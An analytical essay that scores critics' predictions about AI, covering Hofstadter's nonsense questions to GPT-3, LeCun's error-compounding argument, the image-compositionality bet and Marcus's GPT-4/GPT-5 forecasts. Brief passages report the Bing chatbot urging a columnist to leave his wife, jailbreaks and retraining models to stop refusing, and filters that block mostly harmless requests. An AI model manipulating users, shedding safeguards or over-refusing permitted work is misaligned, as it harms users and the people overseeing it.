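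Davis found similar unevenness in his own trial. GPT-3 distinguished an unknown fact from an absurd question, answering "I don't know" when asked the name of the prophet Amos's mother and "Yo be real" when asked the name of Amos's pet lobster. But it also answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether a person can put a tomato on top of a driving licence.

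One commenter on the forum post argued that the warning makes the test far easier, and gave some illustrative numbers. Suppose that one question in 10,000 is nonsense. Before a reader can be 80% sure that a particular question is nonsense, the reader needs evidence that is about 40,000 times as likely to turn up in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. If a warning raises the starting probability to one in three, evidence that is eight times as likely will do. In odds:

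without a warning: 1/9,999 × 40,000 ≈ 4

with a warning: 1/2 × 8 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are the same as a probability of 80%. An unusual pairing of words, such as "transported" with "Egypt", might raise the odds by a factor of eight even for a system with no grasp of countries or bridges. Hofstadter could fairly have replied that rictic's prompt was mostly responsible for the result.

His own procedure also had a weakness. He and Bender seem to have asked their questions in a single session. If so, each invented answer became part of the text that GPT-3 had to continue, which, as another commenter pointed out, made another bad answer more likely. Nine silly answers in a row are therefore much weaker evidence than nine from separate sessions. One of the questions may not even have been nonsense, since a man has crossed the Channel on foot, through the rail tunnel, in about 11 hours, although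 GPT-3 still made up the figure it gave.

Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a commenter reported that it handled all of Hofstadter's questions without any warning in the prompt that they were nonsense. If that one report is right, the fault disappeared in under six months, without the cameras or robot arms that Hofstadter had mentioned. This doesn't show that ChatGPT had concepts that GPT-3 lacked. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on ratings from people, who presumably preferred replies that pointed out the nonsense. GPT-3 may already have had much of the relevant knowledge, but without a prompt that made an objection the likely continuation.

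### Hofstadter changes his mind

In an interview posted in June 2023, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. According to excerpts in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he felt that something in systems like GPT-4 merited the word "I", and he thought they might very soon be more intelligent than people. Part of him thought this would take five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. He found the prospect terrifying and thought about it every day.

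He was especially surprised by the design, because he would never have expected deep thinking to come from networks whose signals run only from input to output. Readers of the post replied that there is a loop outside the network, because each new token goes back in as input for the next.

The change was smaller than the post's title suggests. According to its introduction, Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, and he had already admitted in his 2022 essay that he never expected to see such achievements in his lifetime. He still thought the systems made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, and he had another worry, which The Decoder put in its headline, *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth*. In the interview he described how the progress felt to him and offered no new tests, so it is better evidence about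 his expectations than about GPT-4. But few critics have said so openly that events had gone against their expectations.

### Do errors multiply?

LeCun had another reason to think that language models could not be fixed, and it applies to every subject. Suppose that each token in a model's answer has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens comes out right is

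P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1% and n is 300 tokens, roughly the length of a one-page letter, (1 − e)ⁿ is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 600 tokens, it is about 0.25%.

The algebra is correct, but even if its assumptions hold, it limits the length of a good answer more than it limits what a model can know. The chance of success falls to one half at about 0.69/e tokens, which is 69 tokens when e is 1% and 6,900 when e is one in 10,000. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes that length ten times greater, and the formula sets no minimum for e. To conclude that language models are doomed, LeCun also needs a reason why better training can't keep reducing e.

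The formula also assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong. In most sentences, the next word is nearly certain or several words would work equally well. Whether the answer is right therefore depends on a few choices, such as a "not" or a digit, more than on the number of tokens. If only ten of the 300 tokens have a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer is right about 90% of the time.

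LeCun's argument also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Hofstadter's session with GPT-3 is a good counterexample. Suppose that one answer in ten starts on the wrong track and 10% of its tokens are wrong, while the other nine answers contain no errors. Across all ten answers, 1% of tokens are wrong, as in LeCun's example. But 90% of the answers are free of errors, compared with 5% if the same errors were independent.

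The most important assumption is that a mistake is permanent. A model can't delete a token once a program has added it to the text, but the next tokens can say that the last step was wrong and redo it. Let r be the probability, at each later token, that the model repairs an existing mistake. The probability that the answer is on course after n tokens becomes

P(on course) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

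If r is zero, this is LeCun's formula. If r is 10% and e is still 1%, the probability settles at about 91%, however long the answer gets. If r is only 0.1%, the probability is about 12% at 300 tokens and still falling. So the argument depends more on how the repair rate compares with the error rate than on whether errors occur.

Some users find that models rarely correct their mistakes. In *Ask HN*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News about LeCun's views, one user described correcting a chatbot, which apologized and then gave the same wrong answer again. The user wrote that more advanced systems might try a third or fourth answer before repeating the original mistake, and that a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, also kept returning to its mistake in its long visible reasoning. This is one annoyed person's account, but correction can fail this way. A model that reads its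 own wrong answer as input may be more likely to repeat it.

Reasoning models are harder for LeCun's argument to explain, because they often write out thousands of tokens of working, which makes them more accurate on many problems. If each token had a 1% chance of error and no error could be repaired, a 5,000-token response would be correct less than once in a billion billion attempts. So either fatal errors are far rarer in these models (about one in 100,000 tokens would give a 95% success rate at that length), or the models repair many of their mistakes. Comparing success rates on tasks of different lengths could help show which explanation is right. Under LeCun's formula, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 80% falls to 64%, and to 41% after another doubling. With repair, the decline should level off. A steep decline alone would not prove him right, though, because longer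 tasks may also be harder at each step.

### Answering questions and acting

LeCun's case is stronger for machines that have to act in the physical world. Questions about pictures fall somewhere in between. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input, on 155 experiments involving balance, gears and pulleys, levers, motion and fluids. The models did worse than people in every area and had particular difficulty with gears and fluids.

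With gears, it matters whether a question comes in words or as a picture. Two gears that touch turn in opposite directions, so the direction alternates along a row. In a closed ring with an odd number of gears, two neighbours would have to turn the same way, so the ring jams. If the question describes the gears in words, a model can find the answer by counting, without picturing anything. If the question is a picture, the model must first work out which gears touch. A wrong answer could then come from poor vision or from a poor grasp of mechanics, which call for different remedies. The results are also two years old, so they are a weak guide to the models of late 2026.

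A machine that acts also has to learn from few attempts, because its mistakes have consequences. In the 2022 interview LeCun gave the example of driving beside a cliff. Any driver knows what will happen if the wheel turns towards the edge, but a program that learns purely by trial and error would have to go over thousands of times to find out. He said a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while millions of hours of simulated practice had not taught a car to drive itself properly. According to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, by 2024 he was also saying that any ten-year-old can learn in one go to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher.

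These claims are better than the one about GPT 5000 because they limit how long the machine can take to learn. Without that limit, they would already look wrong. Hofstadter's 2022 essay listed cars that drive themselves in complicated traffic, and robots that load dishwashers without chipping a cup, among the achievements of the day. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. But their makers needed far more than 20 hours of driving to develop them, and a robot that can load one dishwasher after long training may be useless in an unfamiliar kitchen.

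Other versions of the claim are too vague to score. LeCun has said that there will be no automated plumber "anytime soon", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. He said engineers can already build the robots' bodies but can't make them intelligent enough, and that AI was not close to any animal in its understanding of the physical world. In a 2024 interview quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he calculated that a house cat has about 1.6 trillion neural connections, from about 800 million neurons with 2,000 connections each. The largest language models have about as many parameters, but he considers them less clever than the cat. The comparison is a fair reply to anybody who thinks that size is enough, but it can't be scored because it includes no task that both could attempt.

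At Davos in January 2026, LeCun was still using the example of clearing a dinner table. He had left Meta by then and was starting a company. According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), he argued that the industry's work on language models would not produce a robot that could do the task. He extended the criticism to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction as input and produce movements for a robot. This differs from his 2022 argument, which was that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. A network trained on camera images and robot movements has much of that information, so his objection to it has to be about how it learns.

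In April, LeCun said in a talk at Brown University that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). His company, AMI Labs, had recently raised over $1 billion to build world models, which are networks that learn to predict how the world will change, including in response to an action. The university presented this as a sign that investors were starting to agree with him. But LeCun himself says investors have put hundreds of billions into the approach he rejects, so investment is a poor guide to who is right. A better test would be whether a robot can clear the table in an unfamiliar kitchen after a single demonstration. If an ordinary vision-language-action model could do this, it would seriously weaken LeCun's current argument. He would have a strong case if one of his world models could do it while ordinary models kept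 failing.

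## 2022 to 2025: the bet on drawing pictures from exact descriptions

In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a new version of its image generator. Its pictures looked very good, but it often mixed up who was holding or wearing what. Alexander asked for a woman in a library, drawn in the style of stained glass, with a raven perched on her shoulder. The results included a creature that was half human and half raven, and a library with a stained-glass window. When he asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2 sometimes put the lipstick on the astronaut.

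Critics saw these pictures as a test of compositionality, the ability to build or understand a whole from its parts and the relations between them. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus wrote that most linguists since Gottlob Frege, over a century ago, would put compositionality at the core of how language works. The words "astronaut", "fox" and "lipstick" are the same whether the astronaut or the fox is wearing the lipstick, so only the structure of the sentence shows which one is.

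DALL-E 2 used one network to convert the description into numbers and another to turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by those numbers. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* that image models of several designs still have no explicit representation of a requirement such as "exactly four objects". The networks have to learn from captioned pictures how wording affects the scene.

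### Horse rides astronaut

OpenAI's best-known example was an astronaut riding a horse. In May 2022 Google announced a rival program, Imagen, and claimed that it had a deep understanding of language. Marcus, in *Horse rides astronaut*, objected that the famous picture was an easy case. A program that ignored word order would still put the astronaut on the horse, because that is the usual arrangement. When somebody asked Imagen for a horse riding an astronaut, all four pictures were wrong.

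Defenders suggested that Imagen had the common sense to reject the idea, or that it had been trained on the wrong pictures. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a Google scientist, found that Imagen could draw the scene if the prompt put the horse on the astronaut's shoulders. Marcus concluded that the fault was in how Imagen connected language to pictures. He argued that if a system can draw a scene from one wording but not from another sensible one, it is hard to say that it understands the second.

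Marcus was probably right about where the fault was, but the rewording doesn't show that Imagen ignored word order. Suppose Imagen starts out favouring the astronaut on top by 1,000 to 1, and the word order shifts the odds towards the horse by a factor of 100. The odds still favour the astronaut by 10 to 1. If the mention of shoulders shifts them by another factor of 100, they favour the horse by 10 to 1. A network that uses word order only weakly could therefore produce the same pictures as one that doesn't use it at all.

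Marcus acknowledged that he was working from other people's pictures, because Google hadn't let him try Imagen. The evidence on DALL-E 2 was firmer. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) got at least one fully correct image for 5 of their 14 prompts. In October, *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes* (Leivada, Murphy and Marcus, 2022) reported that the model had trouble with eight features of grammar, including passives, negation and word order.

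### The terms of the bet

Alexander expected such problems to go away "with a few months of future research". Vitor, the reader who bet against him, thought that truly solving them was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. They agreed on five scenes:

- **Raven:** a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, in stained glass
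- **Cat:** a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- **Llama:** a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- **Fox:** an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D render
- **Farmer:** a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

On 1 June 2025 they would give these prompts to the best image model they could access, chosen by Alexander, and generate ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if at least three of the prompts produced at least one image that was "correct in every particular". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement. Because some image programs would not draw people, the images could show robots instead.

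The bet has everything a scorable prediction needs, including a judge, but its pass mark is low. If each image had a 10% chance of being right, the model would pass each prompt about 65% of the time and at least three of the five about 77% of the time, so Alexander would probably have won. The bet tested whether a model could sometimes draw these scenes, but Marcus and Davis were asking whether it could do so reliably.

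### Three years of scoring

DALL-E 2 passed none of the five prompts in June 2022. In September, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Imagen had passed three of them (the cat, the llama and the farmer). Google had announced Imagen before he made the bet, so he thought the technology had probably been good enough all along. He gave Parti, another Google model, two out of five. It got a third scene right in its eleventh image, but only the first ten counted.

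Imagen did not draw people, so a robot in a little hat replaced the farmer. Alexander argued that the substitution had made the prompt harder, and he gave Imagen some leeway. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to evaluate AI output, offered to have his staff grade the pictures.

Surge AI first asked workers to guess the prompts from the pictures alone. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a cathedral around the robot, and they took the supposed key in the raven scene for a cane, an umbrella or a doughnut. This is a good way to catch details that graders see only because the prompt mentions them, although people also leave out many things that are in a picture. Ten workers then graded the images with the prompts in front of them. Nine approved the best cat, but they split five to five on the best llama because the object on its rear might have been a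 globe, and none saw a farmer. Only the cat clearly passed, and Alexander agreed to wait until 2025.

The bet's terms had never provided for an early win, but people kept checking whether newer models could meet them. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, tested two. Midjourney got none of its 50 images right. DALL-E 3 got 11 of 50, with Surge AI's raters approving nine of the ten cats and two of the ten farmers. Those 11 would almost certainly have been enough to win if they had been spread evenly over the five prompts. In one near miss, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In another, the astronaut held the fox, but people who described the picture without knowing the prompt saw a tongue or a cherry at its mouth instead of lipstick.

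Many people had expected a win by then. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, shows a community forecast of 90%, while Alexander reports 62% on prediction markets. The Metaculus question required a win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", so forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get.

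In December 2024 a forum user gave the prompts to Google's Imagen 3 and counted four successes, with only the raven scene wrong. Alexander later counted three, because he saw no lipstick on the fox. Three was enough to win the bet, but he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let it run.

Alexander published the result in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* in July 2025. On 1 June, a reader had run the prompts on GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT's pictures, and it got all five scenes right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. He was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. An orange-looking ball had counted against DALL-E 3, but even if the farmer scene had been rejected for the same reason, GPT-4o would still have had four of the five scenes right.

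| Images from | Model | Grader | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 (cat, llama, farmer) |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 (cat) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 (cat, farmer) |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI | 0 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A forum user | 4 (all but the raven) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 (cat, llama, farmer) |
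| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

GPT-4o did much better than the bet required. A model with a 50% chance of getting each scene right would get all five on the first try only about 3% of the time. Vitor's prediction failed on the terms he had accepted. Few people would say that GPT-4o had general human intelligence, so drawing scenes of this kind was not AI-complete. But Alexander's original forecast of a few months also looks poor, since by Chen's and Gwern's grading the first confirmed win took three years.

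### Marcus's reply

The next day, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won. He objected to the first sentence of Alexander's post, which said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". He argued that success on five prompts doesn't establish mastery, and that Alexander was defending a modest claim while celebrating a much bolder one.

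He argued that the prompts had been public for three years, so models could have been trained on them, and that a company could make extra training pictures to cover any known failure. That was why he had thought the bet was stupid in 2022 and stayed out of it. He also pointed out that many different mechanisms can produce the same output, so a correct picture is weak evidence of how the model made it.

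Then he looked for new failures and found half a dozen in less than an hour. In the most elaborate one, he asked GPT-4o to draw five figures lined up on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor who was carrying a wheelless bicycle. All four of GPT-4o's attempts were wrong. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

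Alexander had already conceded something similar in his post. He had asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. It couldn't get the picture quite right. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and thought the problem would be solved by a system that could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue.

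The stage scene is good evidence against mastery, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o had only memorised the bet's prompts, because it is also much longer. Suppose that GPT-4o gets each detail of a scene right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The fox prompt has about four details (the style, the setting, the holding and the lipstick), and the stage scene has at least seven:

four details: 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of pictures right

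seven details: 0.8⁷ ≈ 21% of pictures right

A model with this single level of skill would almost certainly draw the fox correctly at least once in ten images, and would have about a 39% chance of failing the stage scene four times in a row. Such a model could produce both Alexander's successes and Marcus's failures.

All three errors that Marcus listed for the first picture involved bodies or objects with an unusual number of parts. He mentioned no mistake in that picture about who was carrying what, which is closer to what the bet tested. He also reported that GPT-4o handled a new prompt much like the old five, correctly drawing a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

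Contamination is also less simple with pictures than with text, because a model needs a matching picture to learn from a published prompt. Most of the pictures published with these five prompts between 2022 and 2024 were failures, so learning from them would have made GPT-4o worse. OpenAI could still have commissioned correct ones.

Marcus gave a stronger example two weeks earlier, in *Image generation*. He asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, using a new prompt in case OpenAI had trained the model on his earlier one, a horse riding an astronaut. ChatGPT kept drawing a tree that grew out of the monkey, even after identifying the error. The prompt has only two objects and one relation, so its length can't explain the failure. In the same post, Google's newer Imagen 4 got the horse riding an astronaut wrong in all four attempts.

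### Davis reruns seventeen prompts

On the day Alexander declared victory, Davis published a more systematic comparison. It used 17 prompts from 2022 for objects and bodies with unusual parts, such as a rabbit with four ears or a violin with no bridge. He gave ChatGPT up to three chances at each prompt, explaining the mistake whenever the picture was wrong. Davis had already run the same prompts in November 2024 for *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024). Marcus and Davis (2024), in *Don’t Ride This Bike!*, described those earlier results as only slightly better than DALL-E 2's.

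In November ChatGPT had failed 11 of the 17 prompts. Davis (2025) reran the same experiments eight months later, in July, and reported only four failures, plus one on a new prompt. He said that even the wrong pictures were mostly much closer to the prompts. Among the remaining errors, the rabbit had four ears and the violin had no bridge. Davis was a long-standing critic grading his own old examples, so he had little reason to exaggerate the improvement.

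He labelled both runs "ChatGPT-4o", but the image generator had changed between them. Marcus and Davis identified it as DALL-E 3 in November. According to Willison's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), OpenAI launched a new feature in March 2025 that used GPT-4o itself to generate images. A correct prediction about what "ChatGPT-4o" would fail to draw could therefore have become wrong after the March launch.

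Only one of the four remaining failures was a plain failure to draw what the original prompt had asked for. An airplane that should have had eagle's wings instead of its own kept both pairs. The other three were mostly about how things work:

- ChatGPT drew a coffee cup with many holes, as requested, but the cup was full and didn't leak.
- For a bicycle with orange pedals, Davis's corrections concerned a hidden second pedal and an odd handlebar.
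- For a bicycle with no wheels, the first picture still had one wheel, but the final complaint was about the chain, which didn't form a loop.

Given the new prompt for a bicycle with both pedals visible, ChatGPT first drew pedals that were impossible to turn, then hid one of them.

Davis was entitled to mark these as failures, since we would expect a human illustrator to get such things right without being told. But they show gaps in knowledge about cups and bicycles more than problems with sentence structure. They support Vitor's original complaint, that these systems lack a model of the world, better than the five scenes he bet on do.

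### The image models of 2026

GPT-4o passed all five of the bet's prompts at the first attempt, so they are now of little use as a test. Image models took longer to draw a horse riding an astronaut. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT image model matches Google's Nano Banana Pro* reported that GPT-Image-1.5, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and Google's Nano Banana Pro could both draw the scene, while GPT-4o's older generator could not. But the prompt put "HORSE" in capitals, compared the astronaut to a saddle and demanded a picture that was "100% unambiguous". Marcus had already acknowledged in 2022 that someone who knew the right wording might get Imagen to draw the scene.

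ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, needed less help, though the evidence here is one picture that somebody chose to share. The picture, published in Willison (2026), shows a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The prompt described this in one ordinary sentence and added that they all just managed to balance. A horse riding an astronaut and a pelican riding a bicycle are both famous tests, so OpenAI may well have had them in its training data, but the data is much less likely to have included the whole stack.

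According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), ChatGPT Images 2.0 does some reasoning before drawing, which is roughly the kind of improvement Alexander had expected. It still failed on some short prompts. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asked for a spider missing its left front leg. The model removed a different leg, and when Keleher tried to correct it, one result had five legs.

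Scores on larger tests with new prompts vary widely with how the testers chose the prompts and graded the pictures. Abdoli and colleagues at the company Perle tested models on the 48 hardest of about 7,000 descriptions of real photographs. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100, losing points mainly for wrong counts and distorted shapes. The scoring gives credit for each detail, so a picture can earn half marks while missing the main point. FLUX.2, another model in the test, got 50 for a car-shaped mailbox that didn't look like a car.

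To find where the best models fail, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote the 801 prompts of *GenOlympiad* with the help of AI. One prompt is for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for a compass on a boat, with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Under their strict rule, a picture passes only if it meets every hard requirement. Nano Banana Pro passed on 23.9% of the prompts, and GPT-Image-2.5, OpenAI's newer model, passed on 14.9%. GPT-Image-1, the developers' version of the generator that won Alexander's bet, passed on 5.2%. Recent models score about 90% on GenEval, an older and easier test of objects, colours and positions.

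These low scores show that five correct pictures were far from mastery. They don't mean that the models get most ordinary requests wrong, because Hu and colleagues deliberately chose hard prompts, many of which also require arithmetic or knowledge that the bet never tested.

One of their experiments bears directly on Marcus's 2022 argument. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew it, the strict score rose from 14.9% to 33.0% overall and from 6.5% to 55.8% on prompts that need a calculation. For the dice, a language model can choose 23 numbers with the right total, so the image model only has to draw them. In such cases, the image model could draw the scene but hadn't worked out from the description what the scene should contain, which is close to what Marcus said about Imagen. But a better language model reduced these failures, as Alexander had guessed.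 Rewriting did not, however, raise the strict score for spatial and 3D scenes at all.

### A forecast for the end of 2027

Marcus ended his reply to Alexander by offering another bet and predicting that clear failures of compositionality, "evident even to a teenager", would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limitations inherent in language models. A picture of a spider missing the wrong leg would count as such a failure today, and the GenOlympiad results suggest that there are plenty of others, so Marcus is in a good position with a year to go. If he turns out to be right about the failures, that alone won't show that inherent limitations cause them, and people could still disagree about what counts as "easy to find".

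The condition about the teenager usefully limits which errors count. A bear with two heads instead of three clearly counts. In a later post, *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus tested a newer model on drawing a tall tandem bicycle with a rack and panniers. The model put the rear derailleur, which moves the chain between gears, inside the back wheel. Marcus conceded that the average person couldn't draw and label the bicycle correctly either, and many teenagers wouldn't notice the mistake.

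## Seven predictions for GPT-4, reused for GPT-5

Alexander turned down Marcus's bet in June 2022, nine months before GPT-4 came out. He agreed that Marcus and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day, but his reply on Astral Codex Ten focused on the trend. GPT-3 reasoned better than the much smaller GPT-2, and it was still a thousand times smaller than the human brain, by an estimate Alexander himself called irresponsible. He didn't see how its mistakes could show that a brain-sized network would make them too. But he was only about 50% confident that networks develop reasoning abilities just by growing.

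The bet would have been hard to settle anyway, because nobody outside OpenAI could have checked whether GPT-4 met Marcus's condition. He had assumed that it would have basically the same architecture as GPT-3, with more data, but OpenAI kept the architecture, size and training data secret. In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus called the secrecy a step backwards for science.

On 25 December 2022, Marcus published seven "dark predictions" about GPT-4, without betting on them. He first made some favorable predictions, guaranteeing that GPT-4 would astonish people and far surpass ChatGPT. He was right about that. When GPT-4 was released in March 2023, he called it "legitimately amazing", citing its scores on law school and graduate school entrance exams.

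In late July 2025, about two weeks before GPT-5 came out, Marcus republished the list with GPT-4 changed to GPT-5, and told readers at the end what he had done. He had cut the lines about medical advice and about bad actors copying the model, and added "agents" to a sentence about virtual assistants. Nearly everything else was word for word the same. If the same predictions are equally true of two models released 29 months apart, either the models hadn't changed much in these respects or the predictions were too vague to reflect the change.

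### Errors that are hard to see coming

Marcus's first prediction was that GPT-4 would make "a significant number of shake-your-head stupid errors" and that people would find it hard to anticipate them. He didn't say how many errors would be significant, but predictability can be tested. People could read 100 questions and mark the ones they expect the model to get wrong. If the model gets ten wrong and people identify them no better than chance, its errors are unpredictable. The same could be true of a model that gets only one wrong, so a model can become much more accurate without its errors becoming easier to predict.

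Marcus had an example of GPT-4 being hard to control before the model's official release. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned out to run on GPT-4, produced messages declaring love for a New York Times columnist and urging him to leave his wife during a long conversation. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

Users posted ridiculous errors by GPT-5 within hours of its release, according to Marcus's post *GPT-5*. Programmers on Hacker News also picked apart a demonstration of the Bernoulli effect from OpenAI's launch event. Marcus wrote that he would have been impressed by a system that lasted a week without the community finding "boatloads" of such errors. That is a very hard test for a popular product, because even if only one answer in 100,000 is ridiculous, ten million questions will produce a hundred ridiculous answers.

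The router, which chose between GPT-5's models in ChatGPT, was a better reason to call GPT-5 unpredictable. The newsletter article *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that it failed at launch. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, pointed out that people who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got the best model available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the model could change during a conversation. On the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-5 ranked first at its highest reasoning setting and below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest, according to Mollick's remarks in Willison (2025). Users who didn't know about the router could hardly predict how good an answer would be.

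Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) reported that AI tools might be making things up less often, but that confident and plausible wrong answers were slipping past users. Such answers may be worse for users, but they don't fit Marcus's phrase "shake-your-head" as well as the Bing conversation did.

### Old test items and longer problems

Marcus's second prediction was that reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would remain unreliable. He said GPT-4 would solve many of the individual items in older tests but still make mistakes in longer and more complex situations. He was right about the older tests, as GPT-4's perfect score on Alexander's fifteen old prompts showed.

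The second half also did well that year. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) tested the model on 21 varied reasoning problems and concluded that it couldn't reason, though he acknowledged a very substantial improvement over the model behind the first ChatGPT. His results are good evidence that GPT-4 was unreliable, but weaker evidence that it couldn't reason at all, because a model that could reason but often made mistakes would also fail many of the problems.

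For GPT-5, Marcus relied mainly on chess and pictures. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist Marcus calls his go-to source on chess, found that GPT-5 still struggled to follow the rules. Chess is a fair test of longer problems because, to make a legal move late in a game, a player has to know where every piece stands after all the earlier moves, and a memorised opening doesn't help. It's also harder to prepare a model for chess than for a published riddle, since games soon reach positions nobody has played before.

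The pictures are weaker evidence about GPT-5 because ChatGPT still used an older model to draw them. Marcus called this a poor excuse for a product that OpenAI had promoted so heavily, which is reasonable as a complaint about the product. He tested GPT-5 himself for about an hour. It got several of his first questions right, and he said it failed completely only when he tried images. None of the examples in his post tested psychological reasoning, although the prediction covered it.

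Marcus also cut the most useful part of his 2022 prediction, that GPT-4 would not be trustworthy and complete enough to give reliable medical advice. Doctors could have tested this by grading the model's answers to a fixed set of patients' questions against answers from other doctors. Marcus said only that he had trimmed a few lines, so it is unclear whether he had changed his mind about medicine.

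By 2026, language models were solving some problems that were clearly not old test items. In March, Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the study of algorithms, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He added that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison 2026). One success can't show that a model is reliable, since nobody counted the open problems it failed to solve. But the phrase "tripped up in longer and more complex scenarios" doesn't rule out such a success, though it would have been natural to read it that way in 2022.

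### Inventions and guardrails

In his third prediction, Marcus expected fluent hallucinations to be common and easy to induce. This was true of GPT-4, and GPT-5 still hallucinated, although how often the models did so depends heavily on the questions. He also expected the guardrails, meaning the training and filters that keep a model from giving harmful answers, to be too weak in some cases and too strong in others.

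That was close to a safe bet, because even a rather good filter can be both too weak and too strong. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous, and that a filter stops 99% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. One dangerous request gets through, which is enough for somebody to publish a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the guardrails. The filter also stops 999 harmless requests, so about 91% of the requests it stops are harmless.

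Users found jailbreaks for GPT-4 within days of its release. The trade-off is still visible in late 2026 in Claude Fable 5.2, which hands many questions about biology and cybersecurity to a different model, presumably including some from students.

Marcus made a riskier prediction when he wrote that bad actors would eventually be able to replicate much of GPT-4 without its guardrails. By 2024, Meta and others had released models roughly as capable as the original GPT-4 for anyone to download, and people can train a downloaded model to stop refusing requests. The models came from large companies rather than bad actors, but the result was close to what he had described. Oddly, he cut this prediction in 2025.

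Marcus was less successful at predicting the consequences. He had predicted an escalating risk of false information produced with these models. At the start of 2025, he reported in *Review of past predictions* that such material had become increasingly widespread but that its effects had so far been smaller than he feared.

### Connecting a model to other programs

Marcus's fourth prediction was that GPT-4's output would not be something "one can reliably hook up to downstream programs", such as a database or a virtual assistant, in a simple, direct way with predictable results. This is the most technical of the seven predictions, and the evidence on it has changed the most.

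In June 2023, three months after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI introduced function calling to connect language models, which produce prose, to programs that need each piece of information in a particular place and format. A restaurant's booking program, for example, needs a date and a number of guests. A developer gives the model a list of the program's functions, such as find_table, and the information each one needs. If a customer asks for a table for four on Friday, the model produces the function's name, the number 4 and a date, and the booking program does the search.

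OpenAI reported in August 2024 that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had followed complicated formats in fewer than 40% of its tests. Extra training got a version of GPT-4o to 93%. The company then raised the score to 100% by adding ordinary software that, at each step, rules out every token that would break the required format and lets the model choose among the rest.

The prediction was about right for GPT-4 on its own in 2023, at least for complicated formats. But OpenAI had dealt with the format problem almost a year before Marcus repeated the same sentence about GPT-5.

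A correctly formatted request can still specify a date the user didn't mean. Marcus also predicted that developers of virtual assistants would be unable to match users' words to their intentions reliably enough. Amazon's Alexa partly supports this prediction. In November 2022 he had predicted that language models would not immediately make Alexa much better, and he reported that this still held at the end of 2024. Amazon began to release a version of Alexa based on language models in 2025.

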